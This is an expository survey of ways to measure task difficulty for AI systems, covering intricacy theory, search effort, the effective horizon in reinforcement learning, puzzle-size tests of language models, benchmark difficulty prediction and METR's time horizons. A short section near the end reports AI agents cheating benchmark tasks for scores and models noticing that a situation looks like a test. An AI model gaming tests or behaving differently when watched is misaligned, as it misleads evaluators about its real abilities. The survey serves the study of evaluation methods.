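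Computer scientists face a similar issue when they define the complexity of a piece of data as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching to another general-purpose programming language can change that length, but by at most a fixed amount, however long the data. The difference hardly matters for a large file, but the group's example tasks have between two and five models, so a difference of one or two could reverse their order.

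The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett draws the more radical conclusion that complexity is a property of a description's form, not of the behaviour described. Every program runs on an *abstraction layer*, such as a programming language or a processor, that determines what its symbols do. With a suitable layer, any behaviour could have a one-symbol description. Simple descriptions do tend to work well in practice, but Bennett attributes this to abstraction layers tending to give versatile behaviour short descriptions.

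If Bennett is right, a task has no complexity until someone chooses a language for describing it. Intricacy could still be useful if evaluators agreed on one language. But the group calls intricacy "objective", and that would then mean only that two people who use the same language get the same count.

Critics of the thesis also argued that an intelligent system never knows enough to identify true causes, so objective causal relations are of no use to it. Belenchia replies that only the task's designer has to know the causes, while the learner can work with models that turn out to be useful. This reply is convincing for a simulator, whose designer wrote the rules, but less so for open-ended tasks.

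### Complexity in human work

In 1986, the organisational researcher Robert Wood divided task complexity in human work into three parts. *Component complexity* depends on how many distinct acts a task requires and how many pieces of information each act uses. *Coordinative complexity* comes from the relations between acts, such as their order and timing. *Dynamic complexity* comes from changes in these requirements during the work.

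Making an omelette, for example, requires only a few distinct acts, and making a second one adds no new ones. Cooking six different dishes that must all be ready at eight o'clock adds coordination. If the oven then breaks down, the cook also has to deal with change. A count of causal models would treat all of these as additional relations, so a tester using Wood's scheme could better identify which kind of complexity a performer struggles with.

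Later organisational researchers extended the idea to tasks for several people. They drew the acts and pieces of information as a network and counted the paths through it. The number of paths grows quickly. For example, a process with ten stages and two options at each has 1,024 paths.

Wood's scheme also depends on the level of description, because an analyst has to decide what counts as one act. For human work, analysts can rely on a shared sense of what people do in one go. The right unit is less clear for an AI system that can summarize a ten-page contract in a single call.

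### Difficulty as a product

Belenchia defines the difficulty of a task as the "cross product" of its intricacy and the controller's level of understanding, written {T × C}. This cannot be ordinary multiplication, because difficulty would then rise with understanding, and every task would have zero difficulty for a controller that understood nothing. The cross product of two sets is a collection of pairs, so it would not give difficulty a numerical value.

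The version in *About the Intricacy of Tasks* has the same problem. It gives difficulty as

*D* = (*C* × *I* × *R* × *N*),

where *C* is the controller, *I* the intricacy, *R* the available resources and *N* the noise in the sensors and actuators. If these were numbers to multiply, every task in a noiseless simulator would have a difficulty of zero. The formula makes more sense as a list of what difficulty depends on.

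The group's more usable idea is *effective intricacy*, which counts only the parts of a task that the controller does not yet know. An agent that has learned to move around an open grid already has two of the four models it needs for a grid with visible walls, so its effective intricacy there is presumably two. As it learns the rest, the figure falls to zero. Belenchia says a controller whose effective intricacy is zero can perform the task repeatedly without error.

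This seems wrong for puzzles. A program that has read a 3-SAT problem has all the information that defines it, but may still face an enormous search. *About the Intricacy of Tasks* partly allows for this by requiring "sufficient available resources" before only noise remains, but for a hard puzzle that condition covers almost all of the difficulty.

Belenchia also lists factors that affect difficulty but that intricacy does not include. Learning takes longer when the effects of an action appear late, when two variables seem related only because they share a cause, or when the sensors cannot distinguish one state from another. Performing the task gets harder when a solution has many steps, when one mistake spoils the rest, or when the time or energy available is close to the physical minimum.

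Many of these are properties of the task that a tester can measure and set. For example, shortening the deadline for the ten-joule car from 5 seconds to 2.9 leaves the driver almost no room for error but does not change the number of causal models. So some of the most promising task parameters in the thesis are listed as influences on difficulty but are not part of its measure of complexity.

### The missing tests

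Belenchia proposes three experiments. Researchers could analyse some well-understood tasks, predict how well different learners would perform and check the results. They could raise the intricacy of one task until each learner failed. Or they could train learners on one task and test them on another that shares some of its causal relations. The proposed learners were AERA, NARS (a reasoning system) and an ordinary reinforcement learner. The thesis reports no results from these experiments.

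*About the Intricacy of Tasks* suggests another test, which is to calculate the intricacy of Atari video games and compare it with existing estimates of how well each game distinguishes between AI systems. OpenAERA's *Publications*, a selected list of the group's work through 2023, includes this paper but no later title that refers to such a test.

The closest evidence is probably the group's experiment with swapped controls on the cart and pole. Swapping left and right makes one known relation wrong and leaves the others intact, so the effective intricacy should rise only a little, and relearning should be quick. Yet all five learners did much worse, and the paper's abstract describes long retraining. This suggests that the number of unknown relations is a poor guide to how long reinforcement learners like these will need. It does not refute the theory, because these learners do not store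 separate causal models that they could correct one by one.

### Difficulty as search effort

Hernández-Orallo measures a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable policy for it, including the steps spent trying out and checking candidate policies.

The idea comes from Levin search, a method that tries all possible programs, giving more time to shorter ones. A simplified calculation shows how it works. There are 2ᴸ possible programs of *L* bits. If a search tries them all, runs each for *s* steps and repeats each test *n* times to rule out luck, the total is 2ᴸ*sn* steps, and the difficulty is

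log₂(2ᴸ*sn*) = *L* + log₂(*sn*).

For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps and needs 100 tests, the difficulty is about 36.6. If the shortest acceptable program had 30 bits, it would be about 46.6, which means about 1,000 times as much searching.

For the lamp, a short program that sets the switches at random and tries again would be enough. Its length hardly depends on the number of switches, but setting 1,000 of them instead of 3 at each attempt multiplies the steps by about 333, which adds about 8 to the difficulty. The performer that counts in order does far worse, but this doesn't affect the difficulty, because the search is for any acceptable policy and a better one is easy to find. Hernández-Orallo notes that general-purpose policies such as sampling at random, copying what one has seen or learning from examples may take less effort to find than the ideal policy for a task.

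The measure concerns the effort of finding a method, not the effort of using it. Sorting a long list takes many steps, but a program that sorts can be short. The measure also applies more easily to whole tasks than to single questions. Whether the letters "gabcdef" are easier to put in order than "gdaefcb", for example, depends on the method. Swapping neighbouring letters takes 6 swaps for the first and 14 for the second, while repeatedly looking for the earliest remaining letter takes 21 comparisons for each. For one fixed question, a program could also just store the answer. Hernández-Orallo concludes that the difficulty of an instance makes sense only relative to a task with many instances and the range of policies that could solve it. An evaluator rating one GSM8K problem this way must therefore first say which family of problems it belongs to.

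Search effort can be defined without the results of any group of test-takers, so it could in principle apply to a new task, but it depends on the programming language and on the tolerance used to decide which policies are acceptable. It also describes a searcher that starts with no knowledge. A language model has already learned to add and to sort, so the measure may greatly overstate the difficulty for such a system.

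### Hardness in reinforcement learning

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms master some environments and fail completely in others that look similar. An environment with *A* possible actions at each of *T* steps has *A*ᵀ action sequences. In the worst case, only one of these earns a reward, and a learner may have to try about half of them to find it. Most environments are much easier. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a measure that would explain which environments these algorithms can master.

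They start with a simple planning algorithm. At each step it tries every sequence of the next *k* actions, completes each sequence *m* times with random moves, and then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. In total this requires *T*²*A*ᵏ*m* steps, which can be written as *T*²*A*ᴴ, where

*H* = *k* + log_A *m*.

The *effective horizon* is the smallest *H* for which the algorithm finds the best policy at least half the time. It is roughly how far ahead a learner has to plan if it can choose later actions at random.

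The lamp has a very short effective horizon if the agent sets the switches one after another and earns a reward at the end if the lamp lights. Only the right position of a relevant switch leaves a chance that random settings of the others will light the lamp. An agent that looks one step ahead, tries two random completions for each position, and tosses a coin when the results are equal finds a setting of all the switches that lights the lamp about 63% of the time. The effective horizon is therefore 1 + log₂ 2 = 2, both with 3 switches and with 1,000. The total number of steps still rises from 36 to 4 million, because each attempt is longer and the agent has more choices to make.

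Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 environments from Atari games and two other collections, none of which involved chance. They built a complete table of states for each environment, some with over 100 million entries, and then ran two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, for 5 million steps. Among the environments that an algorithm solved, they compared the predicted number of steps with the actual number. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both numbers put the environments in the same order, was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case formula. The two algorithms' results had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did.

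The predictions are more reliable for ranking environments than for estimating exact numbers of steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. With three actions, that gives an upper limit of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ from the worst-case formula. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Evaluators who want a test parameter need to know what happens when they change a task, and the evidence on this is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of 33 grid environments by adding intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. Making a three-wheel combination lock click whenever a wheel is in the right place would be a similar change, since it cuts the search from 1,000 codes to at most 30 wheel positions. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of the new rewards was 0.48 for PPO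 and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, predictions from a simpler measure that ignores distant rewards had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual effects.

The effective horizon can also account for what the performer already knows if its definition uses the moves of a partly trained agent instead of random ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for PPO in 82 environments, with starting policies learned from human play or from similar environments, and report that the measure accurately predicted how much the starting policies helped. The resulting number measures a difficulty that depends on both the task and the controller, which is close to what the Reykjavik group wanted from {T × C}.

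The original measure covers only environments with no chance and a fixed list of actions, and it does not account for generalisation, a learner's ability to apply what worked in one state to similar ones. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to environments with chance. It analyses SQIRL, an algorithm that explores at random and then fits a general function to the results so that it can learn about states it has not visited.

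The effective horizon is more like the Reynolds number as a test parameter than intricacy is, because an evaluator can calculate it without running PPO or DQN, and it predicts the results of both. However, both algorithms explore largely at random, and learners that explore more systematically may behave differently. The calculation also requires a complete table of the environment's states and what each action does in them, which nobody could draw up for drafting a lease or advising a business.

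## Varying one property of a task in tests of language models

Thórisson and colleagues wanted testers to be able to change the size or complexity of a task without changing its nature. Puzzles seem ideal for this, because a tester can add pieces while keeping the rules the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models this way and started an argument about what the number of pieces in a puzzle measures.

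### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The researchers, who work at Apple, turned to puzzles because they could not explain a result on ordinary mathematics tests. They were comparing "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, with versions of the same models that answer directly. The reasoning models had a larger advantage on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one. The newer questions may have needed more reasoning, or the older ones may have been in the models' training data. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which favours the second explanation, but a tester cannot adjust an exam's difficulty to check.

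The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of *n* disks, largest at the bottom, must move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the other *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, and once the largest has moved, must move them all again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers must swap ends of a row that has one empty square. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver must move stacked blocks into a new arrangement.

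Each model had 25 attempts at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models had room for 64,000 *tokens*, the fragments of text in which language models read and write. A program replayed every answer and failed it at the first illegal move. The reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of them fell to almost no correct answers once the puzzles passed a certain size:

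| Puzzle | What the testers increased | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks, *n* | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | Starting at 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour, *n* | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | Around 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Pairs of actor and agent | 11 trips for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
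| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | DeepSeek-R1 solved 44.1% with 4 blocks and almost none with 30 |

On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better, and reasoning helped only at middle sizes. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had plenty of room left. When the prompt included a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi result is the stronger evidence, because the procedure in that prompt determines every move. The Checker Jumping procedure requires the model to try moves and back out of dead ends, so the model still has to search.

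### What else changes with the number of pieces

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objects that the test did not separate a model's ability to reason from its ability to write out a long answer. An answer takes about 10 tokens per move, so it runs to 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. Only the last is too long for a model with a 64,000-token limit. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before 9 disks, where answers are far shorter than that limit. But at least one model cut its answer short, writing that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

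Lawsen then changed the form of the answer, asking for a computer program that prints the moves instead of the full list, which has 32,767 moves for 15 disks. Several models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. Writing a program is a different task from writing out the list, so we still don't know whether the models could have produced the list. But the result shows that the effect of one parameter can depend heavily on the rest of the task. The number of disks hardly matters when the answer is a program, because the same few lines of code solve the puzzle for 3 disks or for 15.

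In Blocks World, the original prompt required the shortest sequence of moves, but the checker accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest sequence becomes far harder as the number of blocks grows, while finding a nearly shortest one stays easy. A model that followed the prompt was therefore attempting a harder task than the one the researchers graded.

River Crossing had a plainer fault, which Lawsen pointed out. Some of the original puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat for three, and these have no solution. With six pairs there are only 2¹³, or 8,192, ways to place twelve people and a boat on two banks, so a program could have searched them all in a moment. The Reykjavik group wanted evaluators to make this kind of calculation before testing any AI system.

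The number of pairs is also a flawed parameter because the boat's capacity did not stay fixed as pairs were added. The boat held two people in puzzles with up to three pairs and three people in larger ones. As a result, the puzzle with four pairs can be solved in 9 trips, while the one with three pairs needs 11.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs and those with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion because the failures begin at smaller sizes. They also noted that with 8 disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the length of the answer could be a problem. This is a good reply to the claim that the models ran out of space, but it does not settle whether the number of disks measures how much reasoning the puzzle requires.

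### Disks or moves

The number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi gives only coarse control over the puzzle's complexity, since going from 8 disks to 9 adds 256 moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) nevertheless recommends the puzzle because the number of disks gives "fine-grained control over computational complexity". A model that gets one move in 200 wrong, whatever the size of the puzzle, will solve 86% of puzzles with 5 disks, 53% with 7, 28% with 8, 8% with 9 and fewer than 1% with 10. On a graph with the number of disks along the bottom, this looks like a collapse, although the model's reliability on each move hasn't changed.

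Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. A fixed error rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in both. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at 8 disks when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of words. This suggests that random word choice was not the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without randomness.

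Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, varied only the length of the answer. They kept the puzzle at 10 disks and asked for only the first *c* moves. They numbered the disks in a random order so that a model could not reproduce a memorized solution, and they supplied a rule for choosing which disk to move. Under this rule, the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counted from the right, gives the disk's rank from smallest to largest. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as *c* grew.

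Their explanation is that small errors build up in the *attention mechanism*, the part of the model that picks out which earlier text is relevant, until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. The resulting formula has two constants: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which an answer can go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

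With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% for 100 moves would give 80% for 50 and 40% for 200. So the formula predicts that accuracy stays near-perfect for longer and then falls more steeply than it would with a constant error rate.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, which included reversing lists, multiplying and adding. The formula fitted well in almost every case, but failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fitted that case too when the prompt specified a digit-by-digit method, so they suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. The good fit supports their explanation only moderately, because a version in which the errors build up more slowly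 fitted about as well.

Of the parameters in this dispute, the number of moves requested comes closest to an engineering parameter. A tester can count the moves beforehand and change only their number, and the same equation works for three models, with new constants for each. Raju and Netrapalli compare the equation's two constants to the density and viscosity of a fluid. That comparison is optimistic, because the constants also change with the prompt, while a fluid's properties don't depend on how the test instructions are worded. The equation also covers only repetitive tasks with a small set of symbols and a single right answer.

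### Repeats with newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to nine puzzles and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They sorted each puzzle into levels of complexity. All the models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. On satisfiability problems, most models failed from level 3 onwards, while GPT-5 Pro solved everything up to level 6. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved a Rubik's Cube at level 6.

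The levels are supposed to represent comparable increases in "cognitive load" across puzzles. One would then expect the same models to last longest on most puzzles, but the leader changes from puzzle to puzzle. Utsho and colleagues also propose that a gradual decline would indicate genuine reasoning, and an abrupt one mere pattern matching. But they approximate the chance of solving a puzzle as *p* raised to the number of moves, where *p* is the chance of getting one move right. Even with a constant *p*, this formula produces an abrupt decline in the Tower of Hanoi, which undermines their test.

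Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a stranger pattern. They gave models the solution strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current board. They repeated each question until one answer was three votes ahead of the others. With this method, GPT-5.2 had the following success rates over 50 runs at each size:

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
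|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| Success rate | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

A tester who tried only 14 and 16 would have thought the model almost perfect. At 15, GPT-5.2 got most moves right nearly every time but made mistakes more than half the time at a few positions. Voting doesn't help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The hard positions also differed largely from model to model, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the model than on the puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate stayed at 8% or less on every move, with up to 12 disks.

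Checker Jumping with 15 checkers of each colour takes 255 moves, as many as the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks. But the number of moves is not a common scale for the two puzzles, because mistakes are spread out in one and concentrated in the other. The results also depend on how the tester runs the model. When Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 work out eight moves ahead whenever its answers differed, it succeeded in every run with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour and in 80% of runs with 17.

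Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so the sizes at which these models failed are out of date. Someone who repeats the experiment with a new model will still have trouble telling which change caused a failure.

### Common answers and unusual wording

A larger puzzle is usually also a less familiar one. The web has many worked solutions to the Tower of Hanoi with 3 disks and presumably very few with 9. In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suggest this may be because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in the training data, but they did not test this.

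McCoy and colleagues had tested a similar idea in 2023, in *Embers of Autoregression*. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was unlikely. The procedure is the same in both cases, so the likelihood of the text would make little difference to a person decoding letter by letter. The group later found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better but was still sensitive to how likely the answer was.

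Raju and Netrapalli also found that all three models were worse at adding binary numbers than decimal numbers of the same length, although binary addition has fewer rules. Binary sums may be rarer in the training data, or long rows of zeros and ones may be harder for the attention mechanism to keep apart. In another experiment, they reworded a multiplication prompt so that Gemini 2.5 Flash had to treat the numbers as polynomials, with 7,869 becoming 7*x*³ + 8*x*² + 6*x* + 9, and then turn the result back into a number. This is mathematically the same calculation with extra labels. Flash was more accurate with this prompt than either Flash or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with the plain one.

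The likelihood of an answer could reasonably serve as a test parameter. A tester can estimate it with a separate language model and, in a cipher task, can vary it while keeping the procedure fixed. McCoy and colleagues' experiment shows the direction of the effect but provides no equation for predicting its size in a new model.

### Predicting difficulty before running agents

Tasks in most benchmarks for AI agents have no single property, like the number of disks, that can be increased to make them harder. Benchmark makers still want to know how hard a task is without paying for hundreds of attempts. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to predict the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, mathematics and other fields.

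They first needed a difficulty to predict. From the results of 497 agents, they estimated one ability θ for each agent and one difficulty β for each task, with

chance of success = σ(θ − β).

This is nearly the S-shaped equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer then tried to estimate β from information available before any agent attempts the task. The most useful single piece of information was *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token. It is 0 bits if the model is certain and 1 bit if it is evenly split between two tokens. Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write some reasoning about each task, then recorded smaller models' entropy at each token of that text.

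| Information used | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

If difficulties follow a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.399 would identify the harder of two tasks about 64% of the time, and those with a correlation of 0.225 about 58%, compared with 50% by chance. This accuracy is modest, but the predictions take little compute. The researchers estimate that predictions for 100 tasks use 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for ten attempts at each task.

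Earlier work had reported better-looking results with a different statistic, AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. Krsteski and Meyer show that AUC is misleading here. Giving every task the same difficulty still yields an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones on almost any task. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raises the AUC to 0.806, without distinguishing between any two tasks in the same benchmark.

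A prediction of this kind does not help a tester vary one property of a task, because nobody can raise a task's entropy without changing its other properties. It may be more useful for finding faulty tasks. A task that proves much harder than predicted may be impossible or have a broken checker, and if a task proves much easier, the agents may have seen it before.

### What benchmark makers mean by difficulty

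*OmniaBench* (2026), by teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University, tries to build difficulty into tasks using named factors. It has 1,431 tasks in settings such as shopping, travel and office work, and describes them with eight "atomic difficulty factors". These cover matters such as the user's personal constraints, changes in the environment, tool use, error recovery and checking the result. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 58.54% and 57.14%.

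According to *AgentOmnia* (2026), a companion paper, the factors came from an analysis of the Huawei team's own datasets, including the conditions in which agents had failed. A task can have several factors, but the makers mark one as primary when they compile statistics. If agents do badly on tasks whose primary factor is error recovery, the score alone does not reveal the cause, because those tasks may also involve more tools or stricter users. To find the cause, a tester would need pairs of tasks that differ in only one factor, such as the same hotel booking with and without a payment that fails the first time. *AgentOmnia* also reports that extra training raised a model's pass rate on the benchmark's harder tasks from 9.16% to 37.11%, with gains on all eight factors. Because the gains were so widespread, the factors did not identify a particular weakness that the training had fixed.

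Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, doubts that difficulty should come from adding things to a task. Bercovich reviews submissions to Terminal Bench, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line, and holds that real difficulty is "conceptual", meaning that an agent should have to work out an approach. On this view, a task is not improved by making it bigger, for instance by adding more images to process, or by giving it an overly strict output format, where an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in front of a number.

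By this standard, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi is a poor way to make it harder, since the method stays the same. Properties that a tester can easily set, like the number of disks, are often the ones that benchmark makers find least interesting. But "conceptual" difficulty has no unit, and Bercovich's best diagnostic for it is to run several strong models and study how they fail. Human judgement is only a rough guide to what is hard for agents, which can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, a job that would take a person days, but may get stuck in a simple text editor.

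The Reykjavik group treated a deadline as a basic physical limit, but a deadline given to a language model is also text in its prompt. When Terminal Bench's reviewers tried telling agents how many minutes they had left, the agents started acting irrationally towards the end.

Judged by the five conditions for a test parameter, the candidates compare as follows:

| | Disks | Moves requested | Likelihood of the answer | Predicted difficulty | Atomic factors |
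|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable without running the system | Yes | Yes | Roughly, with another model | Yes | Mostly, by labelling |
| Separately settable | No, the answer gets longer too | Yes | Yes, in a cipher | No | Partly, while building the task |
| Known relation to performance | Downward, but no reliable equation | Yes, for most tasks tried | Direction only | Weak correlation | No |
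| Holds across designs | Direction only | Yes, with new constants for each model and prompt | Direction only | Only as an average over agents | No |
| Stated range of validity | Within one puzzle | Repetitive tasks with few symbols | No | Weaker on new benchmarks | No law to limit |

### When the system games or recognises the test

An AI agent can sometimes cheat, getting a good score without doing the task. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks for command-line agents in which over 15% of the tasks could be cheated on. Bercovich suggests finding such tasks before a benchmark's release by asking agents outright to cheat and checking where they succeed. If a tester changes one property of a task and the score goes up, the new version may be easier to do or just easier to cheat on.

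A system may also behave differently because a task looks like a test. When evaluators check whether language models behave as their developers intend, the models' outputs sometimes include remarks that the situation looks like a test. Wind tunnel walls also disturb a test, but engineers can calculate a correction because the air near the walls obeys the same equations as the air around an aircraft in flight. Evaluators have no equations for calculating a similar correction for language models, and an artificial-looking change to a task could make it look more like a test.

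## Human working time as a measure of tasks

Counting the disks in a Tower of Hanoi does not help an evaluator compare that puzzle with repairing a website. METR, a non-profit organization in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, puts such different tasks on one scale by timing skilled people on them. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The measure has become very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article, quotes the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

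The hours in a two-hour time horizon measure how long a task takes people, not how long the AI system works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human times to a horizon

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

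P = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

P is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *h* is the agent's horizon, the human time at which P is 50%. β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for whole benchmarks.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so P = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so P is about 23%. For an 80% chance of success, the expression in brackets must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The task must therefore be about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, which puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. The 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

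Ho and colleagues, like Krsteski and Meyer, inferred difficulty from the results of AI systems. METR instead measures how long people take to do a task, which an evaluator can do before any AI has tried it.

METR wants long tasks to be coherent units of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task would be debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

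METR's first study, in March 2025, used 170 tasks: 97 from a set of software tasks called HCAST, 7 research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, and 66 new single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the tasks' average success rates. The longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the newer models' horizons on a larger set of tasks. Combining these results with the old estimates for the earliest models gave the same doubling time as before, 196 days.

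The larger set soon became too easy for models as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written from inside METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the set had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

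*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's position as of November. Horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Extending this measure to much longer tasks will be expensive. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work if everyone succeeded. The measure also can't be applied to a task that no person has ever completed, since there is no human time to record.

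### Whose time

Human time meets the first of the five conditions for a test parameter because it can be measured without running an AI. It measures how difficult a task is for one group of people, and METR uses it to predict how difficult the task will be for machines. Because it depends on who performs the task, it is not intricacy in the Reykjavik group's sense.

The time a task takes depends on who does it. METR's specialists have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended highly ranked universities. But they are new to each project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. It thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert needs, since someone who already knew the code would be quicker.

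*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set. METR had no valid human time for these tasks, for example because too few people succeeded.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 60-minute horizon could really be 26 or 138 minutes. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

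Under the formula, if every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that varies with the length of the task would be more serious. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

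So "horizons double every few months" is a much safer statement than "this model has a horizon of 12 hours". But a company deciding whether to hand over a particular 12-hour job needs the second kind.

### How well time predicts success

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. A version of the formula with one shape parameter, β, for all the systems, which METR had already tried, predicted results on unseen tasks better on nearly every measure than a version with a separate β for each. This is their most encouraging finding for anyone looking for an engineering parameter, because each system then needs only one constant of its own, its horizon. Fitts's law similarly uses one equation for every pointing device.

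But human time predicts difficulty for AI better at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, and found it nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Within that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly more difficult for an AI. A rise in a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The curve could have other flat or steep stretches among longer tasks that nobody has timed yet.

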